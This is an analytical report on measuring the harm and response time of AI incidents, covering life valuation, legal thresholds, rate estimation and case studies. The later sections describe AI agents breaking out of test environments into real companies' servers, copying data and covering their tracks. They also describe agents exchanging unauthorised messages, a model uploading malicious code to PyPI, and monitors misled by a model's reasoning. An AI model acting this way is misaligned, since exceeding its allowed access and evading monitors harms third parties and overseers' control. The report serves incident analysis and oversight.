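Some harms barely register on any of these metrics. Loss of trust appears in the accounts months later, when customers leave, and by then its effect is hard to separate from other causes. A developer can count the people a system wrongly denied a benefit, but the count doesn't measure how seriously the system violated their rights. And an AI system could permanently escape human control before it had killed anyone or caused any financial loss.

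### Putting a price on deaths

US agencies compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount that people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department adjusts the figure for inflation and real incomes. It was $9.1 million for 2012.

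A measure that removes a 1% chance of one death is then worth $142,000. Gilson (2026) reports that the Stanford economist Charles Jones does the same calculation with $10 million per death and gets $100,000.

One objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so a value based on each victim's own income would be lower for poor people. Using one figure for everyone avoids this, but people still disagree about whose lives it should apply to. The US consumer safety regulator adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million, and withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Another objection is that workers who take a dangerous job for higher pay have accepted the risk, while the victims of an AI incident usually haven't. The method also treats 50 deaths in one town on one day as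 equal to 50 unconnected deaths, though the town may never recover.

Refusing to put a money value on harm also has drawbacks, as a recent dispute over air pollution shows. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on deaths prevented by cutting fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the agency considered its past valuations too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's valuation method, told reporters that a zero value for lives saved was "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026). The agency's head replied that it would still consider lives saved. But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* pointed out that the rule introducing the change contained no analysis of health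 benefits.

The same thing can happen in a company's budget, where deaths with no assigned monetary value are easily counted as zero. A developer who rejects the official figure can list deaths separately and work out the value per death at which the decision would change.

### Two measures that change places

Suppose the duty team can give priority to only one of two kinds of alert, at the same cost. Outage alerts would help it catch a faulty agent that blocks orders at 400 online shops, which together lose $50,000 an hour. Giving these alerts priority cuts the response time from 72 hours to 12. Conversation alerts would help it catch a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines to one user every two days. One in 50 of those users dies, and each case costs the developer about $8,000 in refunds and legal fees. Giving these alerts priority cuts the response time from 60 days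 to 10. The avoided harm per incident would be:

| Harm metric | Priority to outages | Priority to conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $3.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Hours of lost service | 24,000 shop-hours | 0 |
| People or businesses affected | 0 | 25 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0.5 |
| Direct cost plus deaths at $14.2 million each | $3.0 million | $7.3 million |

Outages come first if the developer measures harm by direct costs or lost service, and conversations come first on the other metrics. A faster response shortens the disruption but doesn't reduce the number of businesses affected, because the faulty agent blocks all 400 shops at once.

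The ranking by total cost changes at a value of $5.6 million per statistical life, where 0.2 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 3.0. The official US figure is far above that, so its exact size matters little here. The death rate matters more, because if one user in 130 dies instead of one in 50, outages rank first again, even at $14.2 million per death.

This comparison also assumes that the two kinds of incident are equally common. If deaths are given a monetary value, outages would come first if they were more than about 2.4 times as common as the chatbot failures. If the developer counts only deaths, outages would not come first however common they were.

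Managers may well favour the outage alerts for a worse reason. They would see shorter outages within weeks, but watching conversations would prevent only half a death per incident, and it would take years to distinguish that from luck.

### Severity levels and legal thresholds

An organisation can put off choosing a unit by sorting incidents into levels of severity. Perset and Aranda define such levels in words. A serious AI incident involves harms such as a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly have led to a serious incident or a disaster.

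Severity levels work poorly in the basic equation, which needs a difference between two amounts of harm. Moving an incident from level 5 to level 4 might save a thousand lives, while moving one from level 2 to level 1 might only prevent a few hours of inconvenience. And if a faster response halves the harm but the incident stays at level 4, the calculated benefit is zero.

Scales can also miss harm that is spread thinly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested their own procedure for escalating AI incidents, which includes a five-level scale, on ten cases. Two of these were the chatbot Grok's production of sexual deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, and psychological harm from talking to chatbots. Both scored level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4, "severe", in none, and the scale had no rule for combining categories.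 The procedure escalated them only because it let assessors group many small cases together. Ten hand-picked cases are not enough to show how common such gaps are.

Laws and company policies often set a single threshold instead. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model (one trained with an enormous amount of computing power) could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

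The same law also requires developers to report some much smaller harms. They must report even a single injury if it results from a loss of control over the model or from the theft of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

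Other documents use similar numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses, but doesn't mention serious injuries. It notes that the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened about the same amount of harm, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). New York initially chose 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but has since amended its law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

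The casualty and dollar thresholds are separate triggers, and California's law doesn't use them to convert deaths into dollars, so the ratio between them shouldn't be read as an exchange rate. Dividing $1 billion by fifty casualties gives $20 million each, which is above the Department of Transportation's figure, while New York's original numbers give $10 million.

High thresholds also leave almost no incidents to count. Gomez and colleagues list the much lower thresholds that EU rules set for financial firms: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, two or more member states affected, or losses above €100,000. Incidents of that size happen often enough for a regulator to learn from them.

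A threshold for single incidents doesn't suit a harm that is continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these users ChatGPT harmed. But if it does harm some of them, the harm has no onset from which to measure a response time. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The response time could then start when the rate of harm first exceeds the tolerance.

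### Incidents that have caused no harm yet

An agent that breaks out of its test environment may score zero on every metric described so far. The OECD AI Incidents Monitor's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* classifies the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at two companies, Hugging Face and Modal, as a hazard because it found no realised harm. An AI system wrote that assessment, which isn't an official OECD view.

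METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, scores such events by the agent's behaviour instead. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and uses two scores. The overreach score measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. The deception score measures the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the task's bounds, and the highest is for those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

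Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. These proportions aren't incident rates, because METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they looked interesting, took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and got two from companies. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

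The scores are more useful for estimating response time than harm. An agent that hides its activity will take longer to find, and one that resists a shutdown will take longer to stop. But an agent that wipes a hospital's records by mistake would score low on overreach and deception.

A developer can also track whether an incident is still reversible. Gomez and colleagues assess this in four steps, asking whether anyone can still contain the incident, regain control, restore the systems, and return society to its earlier state. This check could show that a response came too late even if dollar losses were still small.

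### Average losses and worst cases

After choosing a unit, a developer still has to decide how to summarise the range of possible losses. The basic equation uses the expected loss, the average over all incidents. Regulators may care more about P(L > H), the chance that the loss exceeds a threshold H. Banks also use expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

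Suppose that of every 100 incidents, 95 would cost $10 million under the slow response, four would cost $1.1 billion and one would cost $10 billion. The developer can speed up the response to incidents of only one size.

| Faster response to | Expected loss | Chance of exceeding $1 billion | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $153.5 million | 5% | $2.88 billion |
| $10 million incidents, cut to $1 million | $145.0 million | 5% | $2.88 billion |
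| $1.1 billion incidents, cut to $0.95 billion | $147.5 million | 1% | $2.76 billion |
| $10 billion incident, cut to $9.2 billion | $145.5 million | 5% | $2.72 billion |

The best purchase depends on how harm is summarised. Expected loss favours spending on the small incidents because there are so many of them. The chance of exceeding $1 billion favours spending on the incidents just above that amount, and the average of the worst outcomes favours spending on the largest incident.

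A threshold gives the oddest results, because a faster response counts only if it keeps the harm below the threshold. Harm that starts at $0.1 million and doubles every 8 hours takes about 106 hours to reach $1 billion. Cutting the duty team's response time from 72 hours to 12 saves $51 million but doesn't change the chance of exceeding $1 billion, because the harm stays well below that level even with the slower response. TechSpot makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's bill, under which 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would not be enough to block a model.

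The right measure of harm depends partly on who bears the loss. A company that would go bankrupt at $1 billion has a selfish reason to care about that threshold and ignore anything beyond it, because the rest of the loss falls on other people. A government has a strong reason to look at the average of the worst outcomes, because those further losses matter to it. Expected loss makes more sense for an organisation that can absorb any single incident.

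### Response time as a target

Average response time is a poor substitute for a measure of harm, even though it is easier to measure and staff can record response times after every incident. It gives a trivial incident the same weight as a disaster, and it can rise when the response improves. Suppose a team contains ten incidents a year in 12 hours each. A better monitor then finds two more that would previously have gone unnoticed, and the team contains those after 300 hours each. The average rises from 12 hours to 60, although the team now stops more harm.

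Legal reporting deadlines can't substitute for a measure of harm. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's amended law allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer that takes six months to notice an incident can still meet California's deadline, and reporting an incident doesn't contain it.

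A target also gives staff a reason to declare containment early or to concentrate on incidents that are easy to close. A developer can reduce this temptation by recording the cumulative harm at detection and at containment, for example as the number of customer records copied. The developer could then see whether the hours saved prevented any harm, and would have two points on the harm curve for every incident, including minor ones.

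## Estimating incident rates from few or no events

The developer considering the duty team has run its agents for three years without a serious incident. That is weak evidence about the base rate, λ, and a standard formula gives a measure of how weak. The Poisson model assumes that incidents arrive independently and at a constant rate. The chance of exactly k incidents in n years is then

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

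For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λn), the chance of a clean record.

### What a clean record rules out

If serious incidents happened three times a year, the chance of three clean years would be e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000, so the developer can dismiss that rate. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate that would give a clean record only a 5% chance. For an incident rate λ over n years or runs, setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the upper bound is about 3/n (the rule of three). Three clean years give an upper bound of about one incident a year, and 300 million clean agent runs would give a bound of one per 100 million runs.

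An upper bound of one incident a year is far too loose to show whether the duty team is worth its cost. The chance of three clean years is 55% if a very costly incident happens every five years on average, and 98.5% if one happens every two centuries, so the record is less than twice as likely under the lower rate. Lowering the upper bound to one incident in five years would take 15 clean years, and lowering it to one in two centuries would take 600.

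Pooling records from many companies is quicker. If 50 similar developers each had three years without an incident, they would have 150 company-years, and the bound would fall to 0.02 a year. Even if the duty team avoided $51 million in harm per incident, as it does when harm doubles every 8 hours, it would then save at most about $1 million a year. But this bound holds only if every developer would have noticed and disclosed an incident. If only a share q of incidents becomes known, the bound rises to 3/(qn), and if q is one in ten, it is back to 0.2 a year. Companies that use the same AI model may also share its flaws, in which case their 150 company-years provide less information than 150 independent ones would.

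### How much the prior matters

An upper bound isn't an estimate, and the basic equation needs an estimate. The usual way to get one from a clean record is to start with a prior for λ and update it with the data. For Poisson counts the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k incidents in n years, the updated distribution (the posterior) is also a gamma distribution, and its mean is

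(a + k) / (b + n)

The prior therefore works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* years. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, and gives consistent answers whether the developer works with incidents per year or years per incident. A third developer might believe, from experience with other software, that the rate is about one incident in 20 years.

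| Prior | Mean rate after three clean years | Harm avoided per year at $51 million per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.33 | $17 million |
| Jeffreys | 0.17 | $8.5 million |
| One incident in 20 years | 0.04 | $2.2 million |

With the same record and the same harm curve, the first two priors justify spending $5 million a year and the third doesn't.

After n years without an incident, the default flat prior gives an estimate of 1/n and the default Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/n, so the first estimate is twice the second however large n is. The ratio shrinks only when incidents occur. After three incidents, the estimates are 4/n and 3.5/n, and the first is 14% higher.

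Some statisticians think one prior is better than the rest. Thomas Semkow (2023) studied detectors that register no counts and found no acceptable solution in classical statistics. Of the priors Semkow compared, a maximum-entropy prior had the smallest bias and the lowest risk. Such a prior assumes as little as possible beyond some stated constraints. But for a rate with no upper limit, the constraints must include something like an assumed average, which the developer doesn't know.

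### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

A few companies have incident counts above zero. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, involving six runs, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

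All three happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. In one, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

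Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more incidents, and if it were at the upper end, there would be the same chance of seeing three or fewer.

Counting the six runs instead of the three incidents gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval from 1.6 to 9.3. The upper end of this interval is about six times the lower end, compared with 14 times for the three incidents. The narrower interval overstates the precision of the estimate, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise against the same company and add little new information.

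The three incidents aren't independent either. All took place in environments from one outside partner, Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the cases as a supply-chain problem rather than as independent failures of the models. Suppose that 10,000 of the 141,006 runs took place in faulty environments. The rate in those runs would be 30 per 100,000. The other 131,006 runs would have had no incidents, which puts the upper bound on their rate at 2.3 per 100,000. The overall rate of 2.1 per 100,000 would then be far too low for faulty environments and might be far too high for sound ones.

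The expected number of incidents next year depends mostly on how many environments people misconfigure, so the natural unit of exposure may be the environment or the partner, and the sample contains very few of either. Repairing one fault could also remove most of the risk, though perhaps not all of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

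The rate also does not apply to customers' use, because the exercises instructed Claude to attack and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but the 141,006 runs could not confirm or refute that.

A later, much wider search shows how strongly the rate depends on the denominator. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about 0.8 per 100 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first estimate, even though the number of incidents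 had gone up. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from settings where such a break-in was much less likely, not because the models were safer.

Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search works well. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the three original incidents, and they missed the PyPI case because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that its environment was simulated. A reviewer that relies on the model's reasoning could also miss other incidents where that reasoning is equally persuasive.

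The count also depends on how severe an event must be to be included. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases that the company considers much less severe, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. A developer that included every unauthorised action on a real system would count more than four incidents, and their average harm would be much lower.

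### Counting from public reports

Outsiders who can't search a company's transcripts can still search what its users post. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's users or developers, and for related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, contained a sign of trouble or surprise, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a stronger model scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

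Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this isn't an incident rate, because the 183,420 posts had already passed a filter for possible scheming and the data leave out the millions of uneventful sessions that nobody posted about. The researchers acknowledge that they have no denominator.

The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, much faster than two measures of how much people were talking about the subject:

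| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

Chance can't explain the rise. If the counts were Poisson, the 95% interval for the growth would be about 3.8-fold to 6.4-fold. But like any raw count of incidents, the count also rises when people use AI more or report incidents more readily.

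Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 removes the growth in general discussion and leaves a factor of about 2.9. If agent use tripled over the same months, that would account for all of it, and each session would be as safe as before. This is plausible, since companies released several popular agents and agent frameworks during the period. Users may also have become better at recording evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention these explanations as well as a real change in the models' behaviour, but their data can't separate them.

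Growth in use matters as much to the duty team's budget as a decline in safety, because both raise λ, while growth in posting does not. A developer could tell these explanations apart by counting incidents per thousand agent runs in its own logs, using the same detection method for old and new runs.

Incident databases have the same difficulty, and they also depend on the news. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, few of which involved a death or anything else a newspaper would cover. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 incidents from just under six months of the database into nine categories, with 81 under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs, and 16 across the other seven. Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and for drift (a gradual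 loss of accuracy) to companies keeping such failures to themselves. A Poisson count of 133 has a margin of error of only about 17%, but that margin applies to the rate at which reports reach the database, and the true number of incidents could be many times higher.

Incident counts from the OECD's monitor also depend on what one entry represents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry about break-ins at three organisations, so somebody counting entries would record one incident where Anthropic counted three.

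Databases can still establish that a kind of incident has happened and give a minimum number of cases. They are most useful for harms that nobody could hide. If an AI agent shut down every hospital in a city, reporters would cover it, so the absence of any such entry is good evidence that the rate has been low so far. An absence of entries about stolen passwords is little evidence of a low rate, because those thefts can be hidden.

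### Learning from near misses

Near misses happen more often than serious incidents, so a developer can count them sooner. To estimate the rate of serious incidents from that count, the developer must also estimate the chance that a near miss would have become a serious incident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked this way since 1979 through its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which calculates how likely events at US nuclear power plants were to lead to reactor core damage. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million.

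Most events fall short of that. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024) counts 138 event reports from plant operators in 2023, of which staff screened out 119 and analysed 19. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2025) describes a precursor from 2024, in which a relief valve at a Texas plant failed to open when operators used the control-room switch. The fault had raised the probability of core damage by 3 in a million.

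If p₁, p₂, … are these probabilities for all the precursors in n years, the estimated rate of core damage is

λ ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + …) / n

The rate of core-damage accidents equals the yearly number of precursors times their average probability of ending in core damage. An older NRC annual report lists 138 precursors over ten years. If their average probability were 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), the rate across all US plants would be about one core-damage accident in 7,000 years. Ten years without an accident would, on their own, give only an upper bound of 0.3 accidents a year, about 2,000 times higher than that rate. Nearly all of the extra information comes from the engineers' model of how a plant fails.

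The estimate also depends heavily on the worst few precursors. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" at a probability of 1 in 1,000, and one of these adds as much to the sum as a thousand events at the minimum threshold. The latest significant precursor in the older report was from 2002. So even with 138 events, the result can depend on how well analysts judged one or two of them.

AI developers mostly lack a comparable model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that nuclear methods assume engineers can specify most failures in advance. Large language models work in open-ended settings, and their mistakes can look like correct answers. Suppose specialists' guesses about the chance that a sandbox escape leads to disaster range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The estimated rate of disaster then has the same thousandfold range, however carefully the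 developer counts escapes.

Safeguards against AI incidents may also fail together. In the PyPI case, the reasoning that led the model to misbehave also caused monitors to miss it. Suppose a model behaves recklessly in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 1% of reckless runs on average. Multiplying the two gives one unnoticed case in 10,000 runs. But if the monitor misses half of the most harmful cases, because those involve the most persuasive reasoning, the estimate for serious incidents is 50 times too low. Nuclear analysts also have to allow for safeguards that share a weakness, but they can look for shared weaknesses by inspecting the pipes and cables.

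Unlike the NRC, AI developers can repeat a near miss. Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty exercise and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the PyPI case, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These figures play the same role as the NRC's conditional probabilities. If environments were misconfigured as often as before, switching to either newer model would cut such incidents by more than half.

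Rerunning an incident can also show that a good outcome was luck. In the third of the original incidents, the model stopped its attack on its own after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. Scoring the incident only by its outcome would therefore have underestimated the danger.

The developer in the running example could do the same on a small scale. Suppose its logs contain 40 cases a year in which an agent obtained a password it shouldn't have had. Engineers replay these cases in a closed copy of the system, and in 5% of the replays the agent goes on to attack other machines. The existing defences fail in 6% of those attacks. The estimated rate of serious incidents is 40 × 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.12 a year. At $51 million per incident, the duty team would save about $6.1 million a year, slightly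 more than it costs.

This estimate is far more specific than any based on the three years without incidents, but it covers only incidents that begin with a stolen password. It also assumes that agents behave the same way in a replay as they would on real systems. Anthropic is cautious about this assumption because the newer models took harmful actions in its simulation only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is unclear whether they would have acted the same way on real systems.

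The method works best when engineers can list the steps from a near miss to serious harm and test each one. Without those tests, a rising number of near misses is harder to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that minor scheming can serve as an early warning, as near-miss reports do in aviation. That works if the chance of a near miss turning into something worse stays roughly constant, but that chance could fall as defences improve or rise as companies give agents access to more important systems.

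### When a few losses dominate the average

Even if the developer knew the incident rate exactly, the average harm per incident could still be very uncertain, as the cases in *Scheming in the wild* suggest. Most of the harm was small or easy to reverse, but one agent gave away about $270,000 of a cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for far less, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still common enough to account for much of the total.

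A standard model for this is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss Z exceeds an amount z is

P(Z > z) = (m/z)^α

Here m is the smallest loss, and α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses never converges, however many incidents the developer records.

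If the smallest loss is $100,000 and α is 1.1, the average loss is $1.1 million. About 40% of that average comes from losses above $1 billion, which occur in 1 in 25,000 incidents. A record of 100 incidents would almost certainly contain none of them.

Fitting the curve to the data still leaves the average loss very uncertain. With 100 incidents, the standard error of α is about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.3. The average loss is infinite at the bottom of that interval and about $0.4 million at the top.

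Real losses have a limit, so their average is finite, but it depends on the maximum loss assumed. If α is 0.9 and no loss can exceed $1 billion, the average is $1.6 million. Raising the maximum to $100 billion nearly doubles the average to $3.1 million, and the developer can't tell from 100 ordinary incidents which maximum to use.

This uncertainty can make it unclear whether the duty team is worth buying. If the developer has exactly 12 incidents a year and the team halves the loss in each, the team saves $2.5 million a year at an average loss of $0.4 million, and $6.6 million at an average of $1.1 million. The team costs $5 million, so even knowing the exact number of incidents wouldn't settle whether to buy it, unless the developer used a decision rule that doesn't rely on the average loss.

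## How long detection and response took in recent AI incidents

In 2026, AI companies, victims and reporters published several dated accounts of single incidents. These accounts give some information that incident counts leave out about how long each incident lasted and how its harm grew. Most of the harm they describe came within hours or days, while the companies responsible took between nine days and several months to find out.

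### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent used an internal software service to leave a note for other agents. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around that date an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

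A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, saw that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the software service and it went down. On July 5, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

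The agents got into Hugging Face's production servers on July 11, and eventually ran code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI worked that out on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public on July 21.

The response time for this incident could be two days, 12 days or ten weeks, depending on which company's response is measured and from what date. Hugging Face responded about two days after the first entry to its servers. OpenAI took its first containment measures on July 20, which was 12 days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8 and ten weeks after the note of May 12. It is also uncertain when containment was complete. The repairs of July 5 looked like containment for three days, until the agents returned. After July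 20, OpenAI kept shutting down work that used the same family of models until July 23, stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and found one more version running on July 29.

OpenAI had three opportunities to respond before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers:

| Opportunity | Days from the July 11 break-in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees messages and internet access, about May 26 | 46 before | The leaders of incident response did not learn how much it mattered |
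| Alarm on June 27 | 14 before | Staff let the test continue |
| Outage and alarm on July 5 | 6 before | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed tests |
| Alarm on July 19 | 8 after | OpenAI stopped the tests and began containment |

A proper response to any of the first three might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did respond to the third, but its repairs held for only a day after the tests resumed. If staff had made the same repairs on June 27 and then restarted the tests, the agents might have broken out again sooner. An earlier alarm would have helped only if it had also led to a better repair or a longer halt.

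The late-May sighting may have been the most valuable of the three, because OpenAI was still training the model responsible. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The agents that rebuilt the message system in July had also trained while the earlier one was in use. Stopping the behaviour in May might therefore have kept the model from learning it. This is an inference from the timing, and nobody has tested it by retraining the model without the message system.

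OpenAI ran monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, on records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the best evidence that earlier detection was technically possible, but it is limited because OpenAI had improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. The estimate also doesn't cover how people would have responded to the alert. On June 27 a person received an alarm about the same kind of activity and decided to let it continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules for stopping tests, so a similar alarm might now lead to a different decision.

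### What two days cost Hugging Face

Hugging Face's side of the incident comes closer to the choice facing the developer in the running example, because the company took two days to contain an intrusion that a faster team might have stopped in hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's own reconstruction, which begins with the agents' first steps on July 9, before they reached Hugging Face:

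| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for targets |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out and covering tracks |

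By 22:43 UTC on Saturday, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers (OpenAI's account dates this expansion to July 12). A team that contained the intrusion within 12 hours of the first entry would have finished by the middle of Sunday at the latest, possibly too late to prevent the administrator access but a day before the copying on Monday.

About 29% of the actions took place on the last two days, but a response on Saturday night would not necessarily have avoided 29% of the harm. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. A few successful steps did nearly all the damage. The number of actions measures how busy the agents were, and a developer who used it to estimate harm over time would give a thousand failed attempts more weight than one stolen password.

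Much of the cost to Hugging Face probably depended little on how quickly it detected and stopped the agents. It had to rebuild the servers they had entered, replace credentials and search its records, and it would have had to do some of each even if the intrusion had lasted only a day. The company found no changes to its public models and datasets, and its later review found that the agents had taken no customer data. A faster response would most clearly have reduced the amount of source code stolen and the number of servers to rebuild.

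The cause of the delay was also fairly cheap to fix. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its fixes a change to its alerts, so that a serious signal now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The company describes the attack as spreading "over a weekend", which suggests that getting warnings to staff was the bottleneck. If so, buying more sensors would have saved no time, just as monitoring alone saves none in the example of the absent executive.

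Preparation also affected how quickly Hugging Face understood the attack. Staff first asked commercial AI models to analyse the records, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to an open-weight model (one anybody can download and run) on the company's own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company advises others to choose and test such a model in advance. The time saved could shorten containment if an intruder is still in a company's systems, but it would mostly speed up recovery and warnings to other people if the intruder has already been cut off.

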